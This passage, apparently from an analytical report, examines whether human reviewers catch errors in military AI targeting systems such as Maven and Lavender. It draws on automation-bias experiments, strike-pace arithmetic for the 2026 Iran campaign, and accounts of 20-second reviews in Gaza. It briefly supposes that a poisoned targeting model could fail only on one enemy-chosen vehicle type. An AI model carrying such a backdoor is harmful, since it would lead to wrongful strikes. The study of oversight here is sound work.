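Maven has had a shared weakness of this kind. Its image recognition was first trained mostly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. When staff tried to track refugees in Ukraine with it after Russia's 2022 invasion, it was of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. Any unit using that version there would have had the same problem. The staff noticed because the results were plainly poor, but a poisoned model could work well on almost everything and fail only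 on one type of vehicle chosen by an enemy.

People make correlated errors too. Two teams of analysts who rely on the same outdated map can choose the same wrong building as a target. Developers can correct a shared model once and send the fix to every unit, which is much faster than retraining hundreds of analysts. But someone has to find the mistake first. Reviewers are a fairly independent check if they go back to the original video, but if they only approve the model's label, they repeat its errors.

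### What a second supplier can fix

Defenders can reply that a military that loses one supplier can find another. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it signed a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Defenders can also argue that an air force depends on fuel, and manages that dependence by keeping reserves and protecting its tankers rather than learning to fight without aircraft.

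Having a second model is a good answer to Michael's fear that one company could refuse to help in the middle of an operation, but only a partial answer to the other threats. If the network goes down, both models may be unreachable. If an enemy has corrupted the sensor data, both may produce the same wrong target. Even when a second model keeps the work going, it doesn't preserve anyone's ability to do that work by hand.

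A new supplier doesn't prevent rubber-stamping, because an officer who approves Claude's recommendations unread can approve OpenAI's just as quickly. Running two models side by side and showing the officer where they disagree might help, but that would be a change to the review process rather than the supplier, and the officer would still need time to look into the disagreement. Likewise, shorter queues and longer review periods could improve judgment but still leave a headquarters unable to function when the network fails.

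Keeping enough skilled analysts would help with both concerns, because they could catch the software's mistakes and take over if it failed. But commanders hope to use fewer analysts when 20 people can do the work of a cell that once drew on more than 2,000.

### The questions that divide these views

Critics and defenders agree that a person approves the strikes and is responsible for them. Much of the remaining dispute is about facts, which could differ between a targeting cell and a supply office, or between headquarters.

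| Question | What would support the defenders | What would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers catch the machine's errors? | They reject most planted test cases, and do at least as well as staff working without AI. | They miss many planted test cases, especially when the software is usually right. |
| Do they have time? | The hours that software saves go into examining difficult targets. | The saved hours go into more strikes, and the time for each target shrinks. |
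| What do past failures show? | People made the mistakes on their own, or better training stopped them from recurring. | Trained people followed a machine despite evidence that it was wrong, even after earlier accidents. |
| Could the work go on without the system? | Units that switch it off work more slowly but still produce sound plans. | Units stop, miss essential deadlines or choose markedly different targets. |
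| What do contracts and user records reveal? | Armed forces keep older tools and trained staff as use of AI grows. | Armed forces give up the alternatives as use of AI grows. |
| Can anyone check the official standard? | Rules define adequate review, and inspectors can test whether a unit meets it. | Rules call for "appropriate" judgment but give inspectors nothing to measure. |

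## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

The approval rate is the easiest number to collect about human review, but it is a poor measure of whether reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. One reviewer finds and rejects 30 of the wrong ones and approves the rest. Another never looks at the evidence and rejects 30 recommendations at random. Both approve 97 percent, but the second reviewer stops only about 3 errors, because only a tenth of the recommendations are wrong.

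Two other rates distinguish the two reviewers. The error-catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects or corrects. It is 30 percent for the first reviewer and 3 percent for the second. The wrongful-rejection rate is the share of right recommendations that a reviewer rejects. It is zero for the first reviewer and 3 percent for the second, who rejects about 27 of the 900 right recommendations. When the two rates are equal, as they are for the second reviewer, the rejections are unrelated to the evidence.

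| Reviewer | Approval rate | Error-catch rate | Wrongful-rejection rate | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Rejects 30 wrong ones | 97% | 30% | 0% | 93% |
| Rejects 30 at random | 97% | 3% | 3% | 87.6% |
| Rejects 80 wrong ones and 90 right ones | 83% | 80% | 10% | 89% |

Overall accuracy, in the last column, is also a poor guide. The strict reviewer in the bottom row catches far more errors than anyone else but scores below the one who approves everything. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the 80 errors caught would have been strikes on farm trucks, and the 90 lost targets would have turned up again the next day, most commanders would want the strict reviewer.

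*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) examines job tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. It uses the term "AI floor" for the score a candidate gets by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. The 90 percent in the top row is the equivalent score for an officer who approves everything unread. In the paper's model, a person succeeds with probability P = c + (1 − c)F, where c is the floor and F is the chance that the person can do the human part of the task. With a floor of 0.9, a reviewer who can judge half the cases independently gets 95 percent of decisions right, and one who can judge none gets 90 percent right.

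The floor also reduces how much an examiner learns about the reviewer from each case, multiplying it by 1 − c/P. For the better of those two reviewers this factor is about 0.05, so the examiner would need about 19 ordinary recommendations to learn as much as from one where blind approval always fails. Planted test cases therefore have a statistical advantage. They also have a practical one, because in ordinary work nobody knows which recommendations were wrong.

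Other shortcuts may score higher than approving every label. An officer could reject every label with a confidence below 70 percent, without opening a video, and perhaps score above 90 percent. Peh and colleagues want testers to use the highest-scoring low-effort strategy they can find as the baseline, and to measure it again whenever the model changes.

They also recommend signal detection theory for checking tasks. It distinguishes a person's ability to tell errors from correct items from their general readiness to reject. The usual measure of that ability, written d′, is the distance between the catch rate and the wrongful-rejection rate after converting both to positions on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 1 percent of good recommendations has a d′ of 1.8. Suppose a memo from headquarters makes this reviewer reject more of everything, but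 no better at spotting errors. With d′ unchanged, the catch rate could rise to 50 percent, but wrongful rejections would rise to about 3.6 percent, or from 9 to 32 of the 900 good recommendations.

### Whose judgment was it?

A reviewer can also reach the right answer without weighing the advice. If an analyst thinks a vehicle is a launcher and the software labels it as one, the match doesn't show what the analyst would have done if the software had been wrong.

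Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. The older measures in this literature are over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Ten of the studies use a newer pair, based only on cases where the person first decided alone and then disagreed with the AI:

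- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose an analyst labels a batch of vehicles before seeing the software's labels, and the two disagree about 100 of them. The software is right about 60 and the analyst about 40. The analyst switches to the software's label on 45 of the 60 and on 30 of the 40. Relative AI reliance, the share of the software's correct labels that the analyst accepted, is 75 percent, which looks healthy. Relative self-reliance, the share of the analyst's own correct labels that the analyst kept, is only 25 percent. The analyst switches 75 percent of the time whether or not the software is right. That overall rate alone would not distinguish this analyst from one who is better at judging when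 the software is right, which is why Raees and Papangelis object to switching and agreement rates.

These measures are hard to apply to a targeting cell as it normally works, because the officer sees the software's label first and there is no record of what the officer would have thought without it. To get one, the cell would have to ask the officer for a judgment before showing the label, at least for a sample of cases.

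The measures also assume that every recommendation is either right or wrong. That works for a yellow box around a truck, but not for a language model's proposed plan of attack, which may be sound in one part and foolish in another. Raees and Papangelis found little research on measuring reliance on such output. Another weakness of the literature is that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, mostly paid online workers, and seven only simulated the AI.

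### What students and pilots did

Research on this problem began with cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the details. (The number of students and the split into two groups match the account in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).)

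Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They had to keep on a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka reports in *Automation* that the aid missed six events out of 100 and gave a wrong instruction six other times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by looking elsewhere on the screen.

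| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same six. They followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students whose responses Skitka analysed followed all six, and only one followed none. (Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, which is why they score a full six in that row.)

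Over all 100 events, the students with the computer aid got five more right than those without it, although Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their journal article that people without the computer outperformed those with it. The abstract's claim holds, by a wide margin, for the events where the aid failed. Both sides of the argument about military AI can find support in these results. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. If all mistakes matter equally, the aid did more good than harm. It did more harm than good if a mistake made when the aid is wrong is more than about 1.8 times as serious as one made when the aid is right.

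The students with the aid averaged 88.7, about the same as the 88 they would have scored by always following it, even though they also had access to perfect instruments. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94. So asking reviewers how much they trust a system is a poor way to predict how they will use it. The students who made the most errors tended to be those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

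A second experiment in the same report tested remedies on 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. The pairs made as many errors as the students who flew alone, though the co-pilots also had to do multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must verify. Teaching them about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. The trained students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, and the training did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce.

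Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professionals made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers presented airline-type events to pilots used to computerised cockpits. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. This is a problem for the argument that responsibility keeps commanders attentive, because assigning responsibility by rule is much easier than making someone feel it.

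The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An officer who sincerely tells an investigator that the video showed a launcher may also be misremembering. Records of what the officer opened, and for how long, are better evidence than the officer's memory.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people stop monitoring a machine properly when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Skitka's students, who had to operate a joystick at the same time, were in that position, as is a watch officer who has to answer the radio while approving targets. Someone whose only job is to check labels may do better, so results from one kind of post may not apply to the other.

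Reviewers can follow a wrong label in at least three ways. Suppose the software mislabels a truck carrying hay. A reviewer may never open the video, may see the hay but decide that the software must know better, or may look at the hay without taking it in. Checking a log of who opened which file would identify only the first case, because in the other two the reviewer did open the video.

### Why accurate software can be harder to check

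People can gain experience with a good machine without getting better at spotting its failures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera of experiments on automation bias. The review found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that people check less when the machine is almost always right, because checking seldom turns up an error.

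More accurate software can reduce the number of errors that get through even if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time and its reviewers catch half of its errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 errors get through. If the developers then raise its accuracy to 99 percent, and the reviewers grow so used to agreeing that they catch only one error in ten, 9 errors get through, even though human review has nearly stopped working.

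If snow arrives or the enemy starts disguising launchers as water tankers, the software's accuracy could drop back to 90 percent. Reviewers who still catch one error in ten will then let 90 errors through, almost twice as many as before the software improved. The force gets good results while the software is accurate, but it has lost its protection for when accuracy falls. It could detect this loss in advance from its reviewers' error-catch rate, but not from its record of mistakes.

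### Friend or enemy?

The most direct evidence on future officers comes from two surveys that used the same exercise. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The last five were harder, with one of the three features completely hidden.

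In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The adviser had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants then confirmed or changed their answer. In about one in nine rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

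Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the exercise to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. A fully trained human analyst persuaded them most easily, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a modest background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

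That curve shows who takes an AI's advice but can't show who catches its errors, because switching from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as the reverse.

The West Point study separates the two. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy to take the survey, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. All were taking a compulsory international relations course, so the sample wasn't limited to engineers. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

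Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against the guide. They sorted the responses into four outcomes. When the advice was wrong, switching to match it counted as automation bias, and not switching counted as a correct rejection. When the advice was right, switching to match it counted as correct use, and not switching counted as algorithm aversion.

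| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following wrong advice, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the much-quoted 3.9 percent needs care, because the 516 rounds appear to include those in which the AI was right and nobody could have shown automation bias. The 8.3 percent in the bottom row is a better figure because it comes from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice. Its margin of error runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

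The 92 percent figure can overstate how many of the AI's errors the cadets caught. A cadet who misidentified the aircraft at the start and then received wrong advice had no reason to switch, so the round counted as a correct rejection even though the answer was wrong. The cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier timed rounds, then out of 100 rounds with wrong advice, they would have started with the wrong answer in 23, and the advice would have confirmed it. They would have switched away from the right answer in about 8 more. That leaves 69 right answers, which means they would have caught about 69 percent of the AI's errors rather than 92 percent. This estimate is rough and assumes that nobody abandoned an answer the AI agreed with.

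The figures for algorithm aversion have a similar flaw. The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258. If cadets rejected right advice in 229 of those, they rejected it nearly nine times out of ten. More likely, the 229 includes many rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusions that aversion is far more common than automation bias, and that cadets are no better than the public in this respect, are therefore shaky.

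The paper also reports two different sets of switching rates without explaining the difference. In its summary tables, cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of rounds with advice and the public in 23 percent. In the text, the rates are 6.5 and 11.6 percent. Cadets switched less often than the public in both versions, but neither 14 nor 6.5 percent is a reliable estimate of how often cadets defer to advice.

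### What made the cadets better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with 14 percent answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3 percent of the original 9,000. They were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

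The public group got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing between the two possible answers would get about half. Many of them seem not to have learned the task, or not to have tried. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following an algorithm described as extensively tested, so calling this bias is harsh. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice largely because they could see for themselves that it was wrong.

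The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. This counts against the idea that skill at the task alone explains the advantage, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. It also counts against the idea that knowing about AI protects people, because AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may matter, such as how seriously they took a military exercise set by their own academy.

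The cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6 percent of the time when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, and outside the exercise it usually would be. In this exercise, though, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. An officer who hears that a targeting model has passed its tests may be in the same position if the tests took place in a desert and the war is in a forest.

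### From a survey to a targeting cell

The result supports the defenders' argument, since a group of future officers did not simply do what an algorithm told them. It also fits Kahn's argument elsewhere that armed forces can train people to use automation well. However, several features of the exercise limit how much it can show about a headquarters at war.

The cadets had to answer before they saw any advice. In a targeting cell, the officer usually sees the software's label first and never forms a separate opinion. Committing to an answer first is a known way to reduce over-reliance, so the survey may have reduced the over-reliance it set out to measure.

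Half of the advice the cadets received was wrong. An algorithm that bad would not stay in service for long, and experiments on consistently accurate automation suggest that people are most likely to miss a machine's errors when it rarely makes them. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, too soon to get used to the algorithm or to become tired or bored. Seven seconds per picture is quick, but it isn't the same strain as the tenth hour of a shift, and the cadets' mistakes had no consequences.

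The exercise could not detect errors of omission, because the AI always gave an answer and never failed to notice an aircraft. These were the errors that training did not reduce in Skitka's experiment.

The comparison group is also dated. Those 702 people, from nine countries, took the survey in 2022, before most of the public had used a modern chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task still depends on looking at wings and tails, and that most people still know little about AI. Their argument is reasonable for the task but less convincing for attitudes to AI advice, because young people in particular have had a lot of practice with such advice since then.

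Cadets are not yet officers, so Kahn and colleagues call for the same experiment with sergeants, officers from the other services, and people in the middle or late stages of a career. Other researchers, including Lushenko in an experiment published in 2025, have asked American military personnel how much they would trust AI. But as with Skitka's students, people's behaviour can differ from the trust they report, so measuring attitudes is a weak substitute for counting the errors they catch.

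### What helps reviewers catch more

Some interventions reduce over-reliance, at least in experiments. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" among those with a positive effect. It requires people to think before they can accept the advice, for instance by giving their own answer first. An analyst might have to label a vehicle before the software's label appears. That would take up some of the time the software was meant to save, but a headquarters could require it only for a random sample, or only for strikes near homes. It would also produce the record of independent judgments that the better ways of measuring reliance need.

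Explanations are a more popular but less reliable remedy. In several experiments in the review, people were shown the features of a case that had led to the AI's answer, or similar examples, and neither had a clear effect. In some studies explanations made over-reliance worse. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect either, so printing "87 percent" beside a label is unlikely to do much by itself. Küsters and Conradie proposed three remedies. Training against automation bias has some experimental support, but showing reviewers how the system reached its result has little. The third, a minimum wait before acting, would help only if people used the wait to think.

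Evidence on whether adding reviewers helps is mixed. Skitka's pairs did no better than people flying alone, but second opinions helped in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. These findings may be compatible, because Skitka's co-pilots shared a monitoring job, had other work to do, and could each assume that the other was watching. A second opinion gives the decision-maker a separate view to weigh against the first. If so, having three people sign a target folder may help little, but having one analyst review the original video without seeing the software's label could help a lot.

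People are more likely to accept wrong advice when the task is hard, and less likely when the right answer is worth much more to them than the effort of finding it. This fits the critics' expectation that reviewers would catch more errors if the evidence were easier to reach and they got credit for finding mistakes.

Almost all of these remedies deal with bad recommendations. They give reviewers a reason to look harder only at what the software has flagged. To catch what it missed, someone has to search the footage it marked as empty, which the software was brought in to make unnecessary.

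## Does the pace of operations leave time for judgment?

Reviewers need time to open the original video, or to form their own opinion before seeing the software's output. Outsiders can't watch them work, but can estimate the average time available for each target by multiplying the number of reviewers by the minutes each one works and dividing by the number of targets. Armed forces readily announce how many targets they have struck, though they say little about how often their reviewers catch errors.

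### From strike totals to minutes

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Cameron Stanley said in September, according to Harper. That averages about 342 a day, but the pace was much faster at the start. According to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which works out to about one every 86 seconds.

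Each decision could have taken longer than 86 seconds, because different people can review different targets at the same time. A restaurant can serve a meal every 86 seconds even if each one takes half an hour to cook, because several cooks work at once. Little's law, from the mathematics of queues, states that the average time per target equals the average gap between targets multiplied by the average number under review at once.

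The number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran war isn't public. If there were 20, the size of the exercise cell that Probasco studied, and each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have had 14,400 minutes in a day to review 1,000 targets, or 14.4 minutes of one person's time per target.

The first day was unusual. Admiral Cooper said US forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets in less than 100 hours, Israel National News reported. The total passed 5,000 in the first 10 days, according to Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. US Central Command (CENTCOM) gave a total of about 6,000 for the first 13 days in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and it gave more than 11,000 for the first 29 days. Subtracting each total from the next gives a rough pace for each stage. The last column assumes the same 20 reviewers.

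| Period | Targets struck | Targets per day | Minutes available per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Next 76 hours | 1,000 | 316 | 46 |
| Rest of the first 10 days | 3,000 | 514 | 28 |
| Days 11 to 13 | 1,000 | 333 | 43 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 313 | 46 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 222 | 65 |

The official totals are round numbers, so these paces could be off by a fair amount. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) puts the 13,000 total at the one-month mark, which doesn't fit CENTCOM's count for day 29. Still, the pace clearly dropped after the first day, so the much-quoted figure of 1,000 targets a day is a poor guide to the rest of the campaign.

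### Why the minutes are only bounds

All the inputs are assumptions, and small differences in them change the answer a lot. Each row below changes one input for the first day and leaves the rest as before.

| Assumption | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, 1,000 targets | 14.4 |
| Only 5 reviewers | 3.6 |
| 100 reviewers | 72 |
| Other duties take up half of each shift | 7.2 |
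| Reviewers reject one candidate for each one they approve | 7.2 |
| The software puts forward 5,000 candidates | 2.9 |
| Staff had finished checking 800 of the 1,000 before the war | 72 for each of the other 200 |

The figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven. According to GZERO Media (2026), she said the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Those numbers describe capacity, and American forces never averaged anything like 5,000 strikes a day, perhaps because reviewers rejected many candidates or because there were too few aircraft and bombs to strike them all. If bombs were the limit, faster software need not have cut anyone's review time.

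If every target needs a new check, the simple formula gives the maximum average time a given number of reviewers could spend on each one. The actual average will be lower because reviewers also attend briefings and spend time on candidates they reject. However, the formula can greatly underestimate the total scrutiny a target received, because much of the checking may have happened earlier or in another office.

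In this war, much of the work on targets did happen earlier. The Israeli military said it had worked with the Americans "for thousands of hours" to build a bank of targets, Hvylya reported. If that means 3,000 hours of joint work, each target would have received three hours if there were 1,000 targets, but only 14 minutes if there were 13,000. Later targets could also go through the 72-hour planning cycle that CSET describes, so a building struck on day ten may have been on a planner's list since day seven. But earlier checks can become outdated, as the Minab school strike suggests, so someone still has to check the target again before the aircraft leaves.

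Several people also usually handle each target. If an image analyst, an intelligence officer, a weapons planner and a lawyer each spend ten minutes on it, the target gets 40 minutes of attention, even if the commander then approves it in one minute. But if all four assume the software's label is correct, they spend none of that time checking it.

Even the word "target" is ambiguous. Cooper's first 2,000 targets took a little over 2,000 munitions, about one each, which suggests that a target was often a single building or launcher. One decision to attack an air base could then account for a dozen targets.

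The most serious gap in the published totals is that they don't separate planned targets from newly found ones. In Bateman and Manson's discussion of the war, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson said that many targets in Iran were probably on the move and that some may not have been on any list beforehand. A mobile launcher may leave within minutes. If 300 planned targets a day get 45 minutes of review each and 40 mobile ones get two, the average is still about 40 minutes, which hides the cases where rushed judgment is most likely.

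Some of the campaign's speed took no time away from judgment. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew that hears about a missile battery that much sooner has more time to think. But former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, commanders have a reason to use the time they save for more strikes. Neither he nor the others gave a figure for review time.

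Israeli officers told the New York Times that tracing the phones of a building's known residents to see who was still inside could take more than an hour (Kingsley, 2024, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*). At one hour per target, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 84 reviewers working 12-hour shifts. A cell of 20 could check only 240 and would have to rely on earlier work or shorter checks for the other 760.

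### Twenty seconds per name

Reports on Gaza give a review time as well as a strike total. Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets there by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). That is about 320 a day, close to the American average in Iran. Israel used at least two AI-based tools to find them. The Gospel proposes buildings and structures as targets, and Lavender scores people as possible militants.

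+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. By their account, the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 names.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right for 90 percent of them. The officers said that from then on they could adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds checking that each name belonged to a man, since the armed groups have no women. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". An estimate of civilian harm still followed this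 check.

If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no place on it. The real number could be higher. A sample of 300 would put the error rate within about three or four percentage points, but only for the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days when targets ran short, officers attacked at a lower threshold, which brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Staff also checked only whether people in the sample belonged to Hamas, not whether they were holding the phones used to locate the houses to bomb. B. said a common mistake was to kill a son or brother who had been given the phone.

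The problem was what officers checked, more than how long they took. Confirming that a name belongs to a man will never catch a man whom Lavender has marked by mistake, even if the officer takes 20 minutes. B. also spoke of doing dozens of names a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 names take 20 minutes, so unless other duties filled the rest of the shift, B. had time for a much longer check but no instructions to make one. Another of the magazine's sources defended the short checks as a choice, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time.

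The Israeli military rejects this account. Its statement, in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. The military denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and says its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently.

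This denial is least convincing about what the software does. According to +972 Magazine, the head of an Israeli military AI centre said in a 2023 lecture that his unit had a tool for finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people took the decisions. The army and the six officers may be describing different things when they discuss the human check, since a directive can require an independent examination while a unit under pressure does something much shorter. The statement includes no figure for how long examinations took.

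### Software or orders?

The New York Times later interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and Kingsley reported that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The 20-second account is therefore believable for some units, but it can't be assumed to describe the whole army.

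Commanders had also changed the rules within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023. An order issued at one o'clock that afternoon let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of lower-value targets and risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars, the limit had sometimes been five and rarely reached ten. The air force then used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days. Five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of new targets every day.

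Kahn and colleagues go further in a footnote, calling the reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect" and saying that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. They cite the Washington Post's investigation of December 2024. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, a detailed summary of that investigation, describes analysts reviewing the Gospel's suggestions and senior officers approving them, but it gives no review time for Lavender's names. Another summary, Yeni Safak's *Israel's AI system used in Gaza attacks has decades of history*, reports that evaluation could take as little as three minutes. That is longer than 20 seconds but still leaves little time for judgment, and it may refer to a different step, so the evidence for calling the original account incorrect is thin.

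Their larger point, that commanders' rules mattered more than the software, holds up better. Units in the same army, fighting the same war with access to the same database, checked names in very different ways. Orders and local standards can explain that difference, but the software can't. Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could endanger, where to set the threshold and when to stop asking for more evidence.

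The software still made it possible to carry out those orders on such a scale. Ynet reported that before the war, analysts had to verify each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Nobody could have done that for tens of thousands of junior militants in a few weeks, and without automated lists, officers ordered to pursue all of them would have run out of names.

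### Which records would settle it

To find out whether the pace of operations leaves time for judgment, an investigator would need timestamps for when each target reached a reviewer, when the reviewer opened it and when the reviewer decided. The records would have to include rejected targets, since reviewing those takes time too. An average review time would not be much use on its own. If reviewers approve 900 targets in one minute each and spend two hours on each of another 100, the average is about 13 minutes, which seems reasonable but is far from the time spent on any one target.

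The stamps would therefore have to be sorted by type of target, at least into planned and newly found, and into people, buildings and vehicles. Otherwise, a fast first day would look careless, when reviewers may only have been confirming work that others had spent months on. It would also help to know how old the latest information was. Kingsley describes a strike in November 2023 on a money changer, seven hours after officers had last checked the target's location. The money changer was no longer there, and the strike killed two women, whom a careful half-hour review that morning would not have saved.

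The next thing to check is what the reviewer opened, which a log of opened files can show. Three minutes spent on the video are more useful than ten spent on a summary page.

The most informative comparison is between quiet and busy days in the same cell, for the same type of target. Suppose the queue grows from 50 newly found targets a day to 300, the median review falls from 12 minutes to two, and the share of cases in which the reviewer opens the video falls from 80 percent to 15. That would be strong evidence that pace was replacing judgment. If reviews got shorter but reviewers opened the video just as often, a better display might be the reason. If both figures held steady because the commander brought in more reviewers or let the queue wait, that would be good evidence that the pace still left time for judgment.

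Much of this information may already exist. According to Probasco, Maven sends each request digitally from the analyst to the approving officer and then to the firing unit. Software of that kind commonly records when each step happened. The Pentagon could publish median review times for broad types of target without identifying individual targets.

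## What past failures show about reliance on machines

When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators can obtain evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as radar recordings, message logs and interviews with the crew. Official inquiries into two older disasters used such evidence to reconstruct what a computer displayed and what its users did. They found that American soldiers believed a wrong label on a screen in 2003, and that American sailors acted against correct data in 1988. The public has no comparably complete evidence about recent strikes involving AI.

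In each case, it helps to know what the system displayed, what people could have known from other evidence, what the inquiry found, and whether anyone could have noticed the weakness beforehand.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

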